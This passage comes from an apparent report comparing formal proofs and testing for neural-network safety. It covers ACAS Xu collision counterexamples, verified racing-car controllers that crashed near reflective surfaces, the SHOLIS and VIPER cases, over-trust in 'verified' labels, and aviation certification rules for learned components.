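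Their method is partly testing, since it runs the networks on individual inputs without analysing the layers. The blog post *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?* points out that testing every possible behaviour of a system is a proof by exhaustion. Exhaustive testing is feasible here because the grid has only a few dimensions, but it would not work for a camera image with thousands of values.

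### Three hundred million random encounters

Bak and Tran then tested the same networks by random simulation. They ran 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the earlier risk estimate, and repeated this 100 times for each type of encounter. They kept the ideal conditions from the proof attempt and drew speeds and angles uniformly from the whole operating range.

| | Level flight | Vertical separation changing |
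|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest drone in a simulated collision (ft/s) | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest drone in a collision found by working backwards (ft/s) | 882 | 964 |

In level flight, simulation was enough to show that the system was unsafe. With 17 collisions expected per batch, a tester would almost certainly have seen at least one. But nearly all the simulated collisions involved a slow drone and a very fast intruder. The slowest intruder in these collisions flew at 928 feet per second. Working backwards produced a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. An engineer with only the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe around slower aircraft.

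Simulation was much worse at finding collisions when vertical separation was changing, because a collision also requires the aircraft to reach the same altitude at the right moment. About 93% of batches would contain no collisions. By the 3/n rule, a batch without collisions supports a failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁶. That bound would be correct, since the measured rate was about 5 × 10⁻⁸, but the system could still cause a collision.

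These rates don't predict how often drones would collide in service. Uniform sampling makes a drone flying at 114 feet per second as likely to meet an intruder near the speed of sound as one at a quarter of the speed of sound, which isn't true of real air traffic. Julian and colleagues' earlier simulations were closer to an operational profile because they used varied encounters and sensor noise. Their collision rate was about 11 times higher than the rate for level flight here, but collisions caused by the networks couldn't be separated from those caused by noise or the intruder's manoeuvres. Bak and Tran removed the noise and the manoeuvres and showed that the networks alone could cause collisions.

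Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, measured how much the intruder's behaviour affects the collision rate. With all speeds and angles drawn at random, eight in a million level encounters ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 411 to 599 in a million when it turned constantly, depending on the turn. A tester who got this assumption wrong could misjudge the rate by a factor of 50 or more. The proof for fast drones also assumes straight flight, so it doesn't cover a turning intruder. Sheikhi and Bak considered full verification of the original networks infeasible in 2023.

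The proof attempt found the most dangerous cases because it addressed the right property and started from the collisions. However, Bak and Tran compared it with uniform random sampling, which is a weak way to look for rare failures. They didn't compare it with a guided search, such as one that repeatedly adjusts an encounter to bring the aircraft closer together. Such a search might have found many of the same collisions, although it couldn't have produced the proof for fast drones.

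### Quick search on verification benchmarks

Verifiers often search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. The verifier in *PEREGRiNN* (2020), for example, samples inputs uniformly and stops if any of them violates the property.

Many false properties take very little computation to refute. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes a set of problems about networks that estimate how long a machine part will last. Six tools each refuted most of the false properties in that set in under four seconds, although one more property was found to be false only after the competition. These times don't show what share of the false properties search alone would refute, because a tool may also find a counterexample while computing bounds. In Webb and colleagues' study of a car-collision network, ordinary random sampling refuted 95% of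 the false properties.

The quality of the search also matters. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) compares two attacks over a verifier's first 50 iterations. The attack that uses the verifier's own calculations about sets of inputs refuted 60.3% more properties than a standard attack that follows the network's gradient. The standard attack therefore missed at least 38% of the false properties that the other attack found in the same number of steps.

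Even a strong search can miss counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues tested their planted counterexamples with an attack that started from 1,000 random points and took 5,000 steps from each. In 22 of their 26 networks, at least seven counterexamples escaped both this attack and a standard combination of several others. These inputs tend to lie very close to the boundary where the network's answer changes, so a search has little around them to detect. The researchers trained the networks to hide the counterexamples, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are in ordinary networks.

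These results are a good reason to search for counterexamples before attempting a proof on any network that engineers can run quickly. They don't establish how much to trust a search that finds nothing in general, because the 95% comes from random sampling on one small network and could be far too high for a network that somebody has tampered with.

### A verified racing car in a real hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, compared proofs with the behaviour of a physical machine. They trained neural networks to steer a small racing car through a hallway with a right-angle turn. The car measured its distance from the walls with LiDAR, which uses laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 beams, but the verifier could handle only about 40, and the controllers in the physical tests used 21.

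The researchers set out to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip, would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. To do this, they had to divide the strip into pieces as narrow as two millimetres, and each piece took an average of 1 to 2.5 hours to verify. The network accounted for only about 10% of that time. The car and its sensor accounted for most of the rest, because a sensor beam may hit different walls depending on exactly where the car is.

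The verifier proved the property for seven of the twelve controllers. It gave no result for the other five, which doesn't mean they were unsafe. Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car ten times with each controller in a real hallway of the same dimensions, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then with them exposed. They had trained six of the controllers with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3. The table totals the runs without a crash.

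| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

With the surfaces covered, verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and unverified ones in 90%. These figures don't support the claim by Ivanov and colleagues that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. With the surfaces exposed, the training algorithm made far more difference than the proof. Two of the verified controllers, both trained with DDPG, crashed in 18 of their 20 runs.

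The proofs could be correct despite these crashes. They assumed that every beam returns the true distance to a wall, but when a beam reflects off a shiny surface, the sensor reports that nothing is there. Ten runs per controller exposed this problem, which further verification with the same sensor model could not have found.

Simulation helped once the researchers knew about the fault. They removed five sensor beams at random near the turn and reran four of the controllers, which were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the simulated runs. In the real hallway with exposed surfaces, the same controllers completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten runs safely. A better sensor model therefore predicted which controllers would perform poorly, and engineers could in principle also use such a model in a proof.

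The crash rates apply only to this car and hallway, and verifiers have improved since 2019. The problem with the sensor model applies much more widely, because any proof about a physical system depends on a description of its sensors and surroundings. Even the ACAS Xu collisions happened in simulation, and nobody checked them in flight.

A proof can help reveal errors in a simulator. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car driving in a single lane avoids collisions on a trip of any length if its controller stays within certain limits. When they applied these limits to a neural controller, they found that the simulator didn't match its written specification. They tried to correct the mismatches but still found numerous counterexamples, which pointed to problems in the training environment. Tests in a simulator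 with the wrong rules would have been misleading no matter how many runs they included.

### Faults found per unit of effort

*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) directly compares the costs of proof and testing for ordinary software. It analyses the development of SHOLIS, a system that warns ships' crews when conditions are unsafe for helicopters. The project took 19 person-years and recorded 330 faults. Engineers wrote the specification partly in Z, a mathematical notation, and proved properties of both the specification and the code.

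*The Value of Verification*, an earlier paper on the project by King, Hammond and colleagues, gives each activity's share of the faults found and of the total effort. The last column divides the share of faults by the share of effort.

| Activity | Faults found | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
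| Proof about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration testing | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Unit testing (of separate parts) | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance testing | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

Proof about the specification found ten times as many faults per unit of effort as unit testing, but it came first, when there were more faults to find. A fairer comparison is with a second team, which spent similar effort over the same period writing test cases from the same specification and found four faults in it, while the proofs found 50.

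The effort for proof doesn't include writing the specification, because the company would have written it in Z anyway. If another project had to write one just for the proof, and this took the same 5% of the effort, the ratio would fall from 6.4 to about 2.1, slightly below the ratio for system validation testing.

Some of the benefit of proof came from careful reading. In several cases the proof would have succeeded, but the engineer constructing it noticed that the specification described the wrong behaviour. King and colleagues count these errors as found by proof because the specification had already been through formal review, though a thorough enough review might have found them too.

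The two methods also found different faults. Unit and integration testing exposed errors in two critical numerical calculations, where the proof tools couldn't reason precisely about rounding. System validation often revealed that engineers had misunderstood the requirements or translated them wrongly into Z. Proofs about the code mostly found overflows and similar errors that would occur only in very unlikely circumstances. King and colleagues hadn't analysed how serious the faults were, and they warn that one project with 330 faults can't settle the question. Fault counts also don't show how much each activity reduced the failure rate in use.

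Little of this transfers to the inside of a neural network, which has no written code for engineers to correct line by line. It applies better to the conventional software around a network and to the specification of the whole system. For example, engineers discovered that one of the ten ACAS Xu properties was wrong when they tried to prove it. The effort figures are also out of date now that AI can write both proofs and tests, but easier proofs still won't catch a requirement that everyone has misunderstood.

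## Does the word "proof" make people trust a system too much?

Ivanov and colleagues verified racing-car controllers, two of which crashed repeatedly near shiny surfaces, which the proofs didn't account for. Someone who heard only that the controllers were "verified" would probably have expected fewer crashes and might have decided that the car didn't need a bumper or an emergency stop.

The worry about the word "proof" is that people who read "proved", "verified" or "certified" will infer more than the theorem establishes and then drop other safeguards. Evidence of misreading alone doesn't show that the word makes systems less safe, because a misreading that changes no decision does little harm.

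### Proofs that nobody reads

The worry is much older than neural network verification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that proofs about programs could never earn the confidence that people have in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. Errors can take years to surface, as with an 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture that stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw. They thought proofs about programs were so long and dull that nobody would read them, so programmers would have to believe them blindly or not at all.

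De Millo and colleagues also predicted that programmers who did believe proofs would prepare less for failure. Designers who feel sure that a structure is right tend to remove the redundancy they built in when they were less sure. De Millo and colleagues called the extreme case the "Titanic effect", in which a failure is massive because nobody prepared for it. Their example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. The specialists who designed it expected every Euclid program to be verified, so they made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs. De Millo and colleagues reported no accident that resulted.

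Other parts of the argument are out of date. De Millo and colleagues ruled out fully automatic verifiers and predicted that no real-life program would ever get the message "VERIFIED". Verifiers now return that answer routinely, and a small program can check a long proof that nobody would want to read. But no program can check whether a specification describes what people want, so people still have to read specifications.

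The article may have persuaded some people to trust proofs too little. In a letter to the editor, Pomerantz (1979) thanked the journal for explaining why he, as a manager, shouldn't look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who also wrote a letter to the editor about the article, later objected that it had contrasted sensible engineering with a view held only by verification's most naive supporters, though he added that there were, unfortunately, quite a few of them.

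### Can anyone prove how a machine will behave?

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that a proof can settle what follows from an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, whose behavior people can learn only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

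Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, give a real example of this gap. In a "row-hammer" attack, a program changes memory cells that it never writes to. Proofs about software usually assume that this can't happen. After such an attack, the theorem is still true of the mathematical model, but the real computer is no longer secure.

Ten researchers replied to Fetzer in the same journal (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989, *Editorial Process Verification*). They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a straw man, because verification researchers didn't claim absolute guarantees and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra, two of the field's leading figures, had claimed such guarantees. He said he hadn't called verification useless, but had argued that nobody should pursue it in the false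 belief that it guarantees performance.

The two sides therefore agreed that a proof can't guarantee how a machine behaves. They disagreed about whether anyone believed it could, and neither side offered any measurements of what people believed.

In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) offers a quick refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every real program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This is a fair answer to the literal claim, but it shows how little the word "verified" means without a specification. Any pedestrian detector could be called verified if the specification required only that its answer either is or isn't "pedestrian".

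### The VIPER dispute

This argument led to a lawsuit over commercial claims about a chip called VIPER. Researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed VIPER in the 1980s for uses such as aircraft controls and nuclear power stations. They described it at four levels of detail, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates, and meant to prove that each lower level matched the one above.

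Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge proved the first link with more than a million machine-checked steps. But as Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, both descriptions used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof would have succeeded even if the unit added numbers wrongly. Cohn stopped work on the next link after more than seven million steps, with the proof unfinished. The designers relied on simulation and case-by-case checks for the link to the logic gates.

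Advertisements for VIPER didn't mention these gaps. One promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. The head of the research establishment described VIPER as "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", according to a newspaper article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991). Cohn warned that the word "verified" must never give people a false sense of security. Reviewers commissioned by NASA concluded that the designers had simulated the chip intensively and checked it informally, but had not formally verified it.

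VIPER's first commercial user, an Australian railway-signalling company, asked for assurances that the chip could meet the claims made for it and threatened legal action, according to a press report included in an email from Windley (1990). In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a small British company licensed to develop software for the chip, sued the Ministry of Defence for negligent misrepresentation. Charter alleged that nobody had proved the design and that it had wasted its money as a result. The ministry denied this. Charter then went out of business and dropped the case, so no court ruled on what "proved" means. A defence minister told Parliament that theoreticians were still debating the point, but that nobody had found an error in the design (Hansard, 1991).

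The dispute is good evidence that sellers can claim more than a theorem establishes and that a buyer can lose money as a result, but not that anyone dropped a safeguard. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that two manufacturers made the chip by different processes, as insurance against production errors. The designers also made it stop whenever it detected an error in its own state. The promise of a proof didn't win over many customers either. Potential buyers were reluctant to give up established processors, even ones with known bugs, for a new chip that was too simple and slow for many uses.

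### Why specialists were not alarmed

Rushby wrote in 2009 that Fetzer's warning had not alarmed most verification researchers because they already knew about these hazards. He recommended that engineers reduce the hazards to the level of risk accepted for the system, rather than ignore them or make heroic efforts to eliminate them.

Engineers can challenge the specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and checking that statements that should be false produce counterexamples. When researchers ran tools on a number of specifications that their writers had never checked by machine, they found flaws in most of them. Rushby also insists on thorough testing of safety-critical software, even after comprehensive verification.

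Rushby's advice protects people who have the time and training to follow it, but managers, customers and operators often see only the label. Even specialists need time to work out what a theorem covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher, needed about a week of work to understand the main theorem in the machine-checked proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel well enough to give two lectures on it. Rushby also finds that people outside the field worry most about bugs in the proof tool, whereas in his experience the main danger is mistakes in the formal statements.

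### Security theatre

Cullen and colleagues apply the worry to neural networks. They show that a certificate doesn't establish that an answer is right or that nobody has attacked the input, but words like "certified" and "guarantee" suggest broad protection. A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other security measures. They conclude that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", meaning the certificates make people feel safer without making them much safer.

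Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still protection, but they think the way researchers and companies present certificates makes complacency likely, with less effort going into other defences and further research. Some might answer that certificates are for technical users and that public expectations aren't the researchers' responsibility. Cullen and colleagues reply that people without technical training will also make decisions based on certificates, and will overestimate them unless somebody explains their limits.

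Both views can be right. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 dangerous errors a year, 20 of them caused by small pixel changes, and a human reviewer catches half of all the errors, leaving 500. Certificates that rule out the pixel-change errors reduce that number to 490, a small benefit. If the company then decides it no longer needs the reviewer, the number rises to 980. The certificates do harm only if people respond to them by removing a more useful safeguard.

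### How strong is the evidence of over-trust?

Murray and van Oorschot come closest to measuring how people read such claims. In February 2018 they found that Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". One of the top search results for the seL4 proofs was a page explaining that the proofs don't guarantee this. They suggest that experts use "secure" to mean that a system resists attackers with certain stated abilities, while the public takes it to mean that no attack can succeed.

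A count of web pages is weak evidence about beliefs, though. Some of those pages may have quoted "unhackable" to reject it, and none show whether anyone dropped a safeguard. The main evidence on that point is the design of Euclid. There is also evidence of the opposite error, including Pomerantz's letter and the buyers who preferred chips with known bugs to VIPER.

None of these authors measured how engineers, assessors or users read a proof claim about a neural network. Cullen and colleagues call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations, and note that such studies have begun for privacy guarantees. An experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same evidence about a detector, but describe the detector to one group as "formally verified" and to the other as "checked for small pixel changes around 1,000 images".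 They could then ask both groups how often the detector will fail and which safeguards they would keep.

Over-trust in network proofs is a plausible but untested hypothesis. It is plausible enough to justify describing proofs more carefully, since that takes little effort. Other people's misunderstandings don't change what a proof establishes, so they are no reason for a careful assessor to give it less weight.

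### When proofs become cheap

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that AI has removed one reason to trust the word "verified". When a proof took experts years, people could assume the experts hadn't spent that effort on a trivial property. Other researchers also reviewed and built on the best-known verified systems, and still found bugs in them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than people can review this way.

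Tolmach and Klaus give examples of what can go wrong. They work for a verification company and have an interest in convincing customers that specifications need experts, but the examples come from published research. In one, researchers asked an AI tool to translate a deliberately false statement, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", into formal logic. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The tool translated x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

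The same mistake is possible with neural networks. If an engineer mistypes a speed range so that the minimum is higher than the maximum, the specification covers no inputs at all, and a verifier can correctly prove any property of the network. Engineers can catch this by also running the verifier on the opposite property. If it proves both, the input set is empty.

Other errors are harder to catch. In a test of AI-written models of real software systems, the models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the code they were supposed to describe. A proof about a model that doesn't match the code may not hold for the product. De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that a proof is valuable only if people derive the specification independently of the program. When one AI system writes the model, the specification and the proof, a single misunderstanding can affect all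 three.

Keles suggests that people name the specific properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Some developers already do something like this. According to Keles, Anthropic and Theorem stated the limits of their crash-freedom proofs when they announced them.

### Statistical certificates

Statistical results can mislead people in the same way. Cullen and colleagues include randomized smoothing among the methods they criticise. In this method, a program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The more often that answer wins, the larger the certified radius:

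r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on how often the top answer appears, p₂ is an upper limit on how often the runner-up does, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

Shortening this to "certified robust" can hide two conditions. The program estimates p₁ and p₂ from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, up to ten false certificates in 10,000 would be unsurprising. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies, so it doesn't cover a product that runs the network once on the original image to save computing time.

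Failure rates can be misread too. A detector with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per image is "99.99% reliable", but at 30 images a second it would fail about once every five and a half minutes. If the tester estimated the rate by fitting a curve to the scores, as RoMA does, the rate also depends on the assumed shape of that curve. Calling such a rate "definitive" would hide that assumption, just as calling a system "proved" can hide an assumption about a sensor.

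A failure rate with a confidence level shows readers that some doubt remains, whereas the word "proved" doesn't. Murray and van Oorschot note that the results of fuzzing (testing with generated inputs) depend on assumptions, as proofs do, but people rarely describe them as guarantees.

### What to report beside a result

As a remedy, Cohn proposed in 1989 that anyone who calls a system "verified" should state which features the proof leaves out, how detailed the model is, and what the proof assumes about normal operation. Keles adds that they should list everything the proof relies on but does not prove. For neural networks, five items would cover most of this. The table applies them to the racing car.

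| What to report | Racing-car controllers |
|---|---|
| Property | The car stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds |
| Inputs covered | Any starting point in a 20-centimetre-wide strip of one hallway |
| Assumptions | Every sensor beam returns the true distance to a wall, and the car moves as the model predicts |
| Tool | The verifier's name and version, how it handles rounding, and any false proofs it is known to have given |
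| Cases not covered | Shiny surfaces, other hallways, obstacles, and anything after seven seconds |

A buyer who read the third row would know to look for glass and polished metal. The last row is the most useful for preventing the harm De Millo and colleagues feared, especially if the manufacturer names a safeguard for each case, such as a bumper for shiny surfaces. An engineer who later wants to remove the bumper can then see what it is for.

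Statistical results need similar details: the number of tests and failures, the confidence level, where the inputs came from, any conditions the tests left out, and any earlier versions that failed.

Murray and van Oorschot warn that long lists of conditions can become fine print. The seL4 developers' careful explanation didn't stop other people from calling the system unhackable. The main condition therefore belongs in the same sentence as the claim. "The car stays clear of the walls for seven seconds in this hallway if its sensor readings are accurate" is short enough to replace "formally verified" in an advertisement.

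## What weight do certification rules give to proof and to testing?

When a product needs official approval, standards and regulators' guidance determine how much a proof or a test counts as evidence. Aviation's rules, which are among the most detailed, let proof replace some tests of ordinary software, but regulators haven't yet settled on an equivalent rule for neural networks.

### When a proof can replace a test

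DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft, dates from 2011 and mostly regulates how developers work. They write requirements for the whole program, break these into low-level requirements for individual functions, and link every piece of code to a requirement. They then test the program against its requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs. How much of this they must do depends on the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it wouldn't affect safety. The limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to failure conditions of the aircraft, and DO-178C doesn't require developers to demonstrate a failure rate for the software.

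Developers must also measure how much of the code their tests execute, which DO-178C calls structural coverage. If no test executes a statement, the tests or the requirements may be incomplete, or the statement may not belong in the program.

DO-333, a supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, lets developers use formal verification in place of some tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises both documents in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, explained that the supplement applies only when formal analysis replaces some testing, so developers who add proofs to a full set of tests don't need it.

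Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the conditions. The verification tool must be sound. Developers have to identify and justify every assumption behind a proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send. If they prove a property of the source code, they must also show that it still holds for the compiled program that runs on the aircraft. Four activities then take the place of structural coverage:

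- checking that there is a proof for every requirement it is meant to cover, and that its assumptions hold;
- checking that the requirements are complete, so that they specify an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output;
- showing that no output depends on an input it shouldn't depend on;
- looking for code that no requirement calls for, by review or by some analysis other than a formal one.

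The second activity checks that the requirements are complete, because proofs and tests can both miss errors in cases that no requirement covers. Suppose one requirement limits a rudder to 30 degrees below 200 knots and another limits it to 10 degrees above 200 knots. A tool could prove that the program meets both no matter what it does at exactly 200 knots, because neither requirement covers that speed. A completeness check would find that gap. Moy and Ledinot point out that formal methods can't find every missing requirement, so part of the check is manual.

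Even when developers use proof, DO-178C still requires them to test the software together with its hardware. These tests can expose compiler errors that a proof about source code would miss.

### Airbus's proofs in place of unit tests

In one well-documented case, authorities accepted proofs instead of tests from Airbus. Its engineers traditionally ran unit tests on each function of a program. For parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M, they replaced some of these tests with proofs. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems dates the A380 work to 2002.

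For each function, an engineer states in formal logic what must be true before and after it runs. An engineer then writes the code, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets this specification. DO-178B, the version of the standard in force at the time, did not provide for this approach, so Airbus worked with the certification authorities to get it authorised as an alternative method.

Airbus kept many of its tests. Its engineers had written the requirements for the whole program in ordinary language, so they used tests to check how the functions worked together. They also tested timing and hardware-dependent behaviour, and analysed the compiler's output. Moy and Ledinot report that the method still took less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because it made maintenance easier. Employees of Airbus and of Dassault-Aviation, another aircraft manufacturer, helped write the article,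 so an independent measurement of the savings would be more convincing.

Dassault used proof differently, in experiments on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets. Its engineers wanted to show that abnormal inputs couldn't violate any of a few hundred assumptions inside the program. One tool proved about 85% of these by calculating the range of values each variable could take, and other tools proved the rest. Dassault had previously checked the assumptions by hand because it had judged testing them to be costly and inconclusive, so the proofs strengthened a manual analysis and didn't replace any tests.

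Although developers were allowed to use proofs, NASA expected them to need guidance beyond DO-333 to do so. In 2012 it commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins that led to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*.

### Why neural networks don't fit these rules

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why DO-178C works poorly for networks. Structural coverage becomes almost meaningless because the program uses the whole network for every input, so a single test can achieve 100%. Developers also can't link an individual weight to a requirement, since the behaviour they want is mostly implicit in the training data.

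DO-333 doesn't solve the problem, because its completeness check passes only if the requirements specify an output for every input condition. The ten ACAS Xu properties fall far short of this, and nobody could write such requirements for a pedestrian detector.

The conventional code around a network can and must still follow the existing rules. In guidance for a University of York programme on autonomous systems, Khlaaf and Ryan describe running a standard analysis tool on the source code of YOLO, a widely used object-recognition system. The tool found memory leaks and unchecked operations that could cause the program to load incorrect but plausible weights. A proof about the intended network would not apply to a network running with those weights.

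### EASA's objectives for machine learning

EASA's concept papers describe what it expects from learned components and guide early applicants while standards are still being developed. The second issue appeared in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present, and invited comments until 12 August.

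According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the second issue requires developers to choose suitable performance measures and test the network on independent data that reflects its intended use. They must also show that it is robust to small disturbances and unusual situations. EASA is exploring formal methods, among other techniques, as ways to meet such objectives, so developers can't yet assume that a proof will replace a test. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

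EASA initially accepts only applications in which no learned component is at level A or B. This limits the weight of both proof and testing, because even a complete proof wouldn't bring a level A network within the guidance.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. It lists robustness testing among the evidence it expects, but doesn't mention proof or give a failure rate that every system must meet.

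EASA has also started to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

### Two ways to show that a network generalises

In one of its objectives, EASA asks for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse a network could perform on new inputs than on the data its developers have already used. The usual bounds are statistical, such as those from Hoeffding's inequality. They hold at a stated confidence level, and only if the test inputs match the operational profile.

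Proof can sometimes bound a network's error without a confidence level. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a method from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics maker. The method divides the possible inputs into regions and uses a verifier to try to prove that the network's error stays below a limit everywhere in each region. Where a proof fails, engineers collect or generate more data and divide the region further. Collins used the method to verify a network that performs an avionics function.

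This works only for networks with few inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into 20 intervals gives 3.2 million regions, but dividing each of a small image's 3,072 values into two gives more than 10⁹²⁴. Engineers must also know how the correct output varies between data points, which they can find out when a network imitates an existing algorithm but not when it recognises pedestrians.

If engineers give a verifier a separate range for each input, the input set may include combinations that never occur, such as an aircraft flying very slowly at its maximum altitude. The verifier may then report a counterexample that doesn't matter. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu proposes a tighter boundary around the real operating conditions, in a form that current verifiers can handle.

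EASA and Collins investigated formal methods in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which reported in 2023, using a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings to help plan maintenance on the ground. The project found that formal methods, with supporting statistical techniques, could help assess robustness and intended behaviour for several of EASA's objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. The findings support using proof as evidence, but they come from a low-risk application and don't commit EASA to accepting a proof instead of tests.

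### A joint standard that is still a draft

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for learned components in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). An earlier ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The two bodies missed the June date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

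The first edition will cover only networks that stay fixed after supervised training, at level C or below. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The 2025 slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which suggests that measured error rates will play an important role. The slides don't list proof as a requirement. Developers would derive the required performance from the system that contains the network, so the draft has no single failure rate for all products.

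The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network. It has told manufacturers that it will expect evidence about six characteristics, including expected error, confidence in the output, and sensitivity to changes in the input. The FAA defines the first two statistically. A proof could contribute most naturally to the third, by showing a limit on how much the output can change.

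### The evidence for a network that recommends altitudes

Collins has agreed with the FAA on how to show that one neural network complies with the rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this network as a low-risk trial, and it is at level D because the pilot makes the final decision.

Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements. The two sides then agreed on how Collins would meet the rules in this case, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe this evidence without mentioning a proof.

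This case shows that test results can be acceptable as the main verification evidence for a low-risk network. The FAA might also accept a proof, and it might not accept test results as the main evidence for a network that could cause a crash.

Boeing has also taken part in formal verification. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* applied a verifier to two Boeing networks to find conditions in which they operate safely and counterexamples where safety can't be guaranteed. But this was a research study, and it set no precedent like Airbus's agreement with the authorities on unit proofs.

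### Cars and general AI standards

The main international document on AI safety in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes it as covering safety throughout the development and use of AI. Manufacturers set safety requirements for the AI component and build an assurance argument that it meets them. They can choose their verification methods. The SAE report also covers verification methods but sets no mandatory requirements.

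The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Its 2021 overview groups the methods as statistical, formal or empirical, and its second part, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods. Engineers can use these documents to choose and carry out an assessment, but the documents don't establish whether a product is safe enough to sell.

AMLAS is a University of York method for building an assurance case for a learned component. It names both testing and formal verification as forms of verification evidence. Developers must justify their choice by connecting the results to the component's safety requirements.

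The table compares these documents as of early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Role of proof | Numerical failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | In use | Can replace some tests, under strict conditions | None for software |
| EASA's concept papers | Guidance, with a third issue proposed | Optional, with no general right to replace tests | No universal figure, but developers need measurable bounds |
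| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | No requirement announced | Depends on the system |
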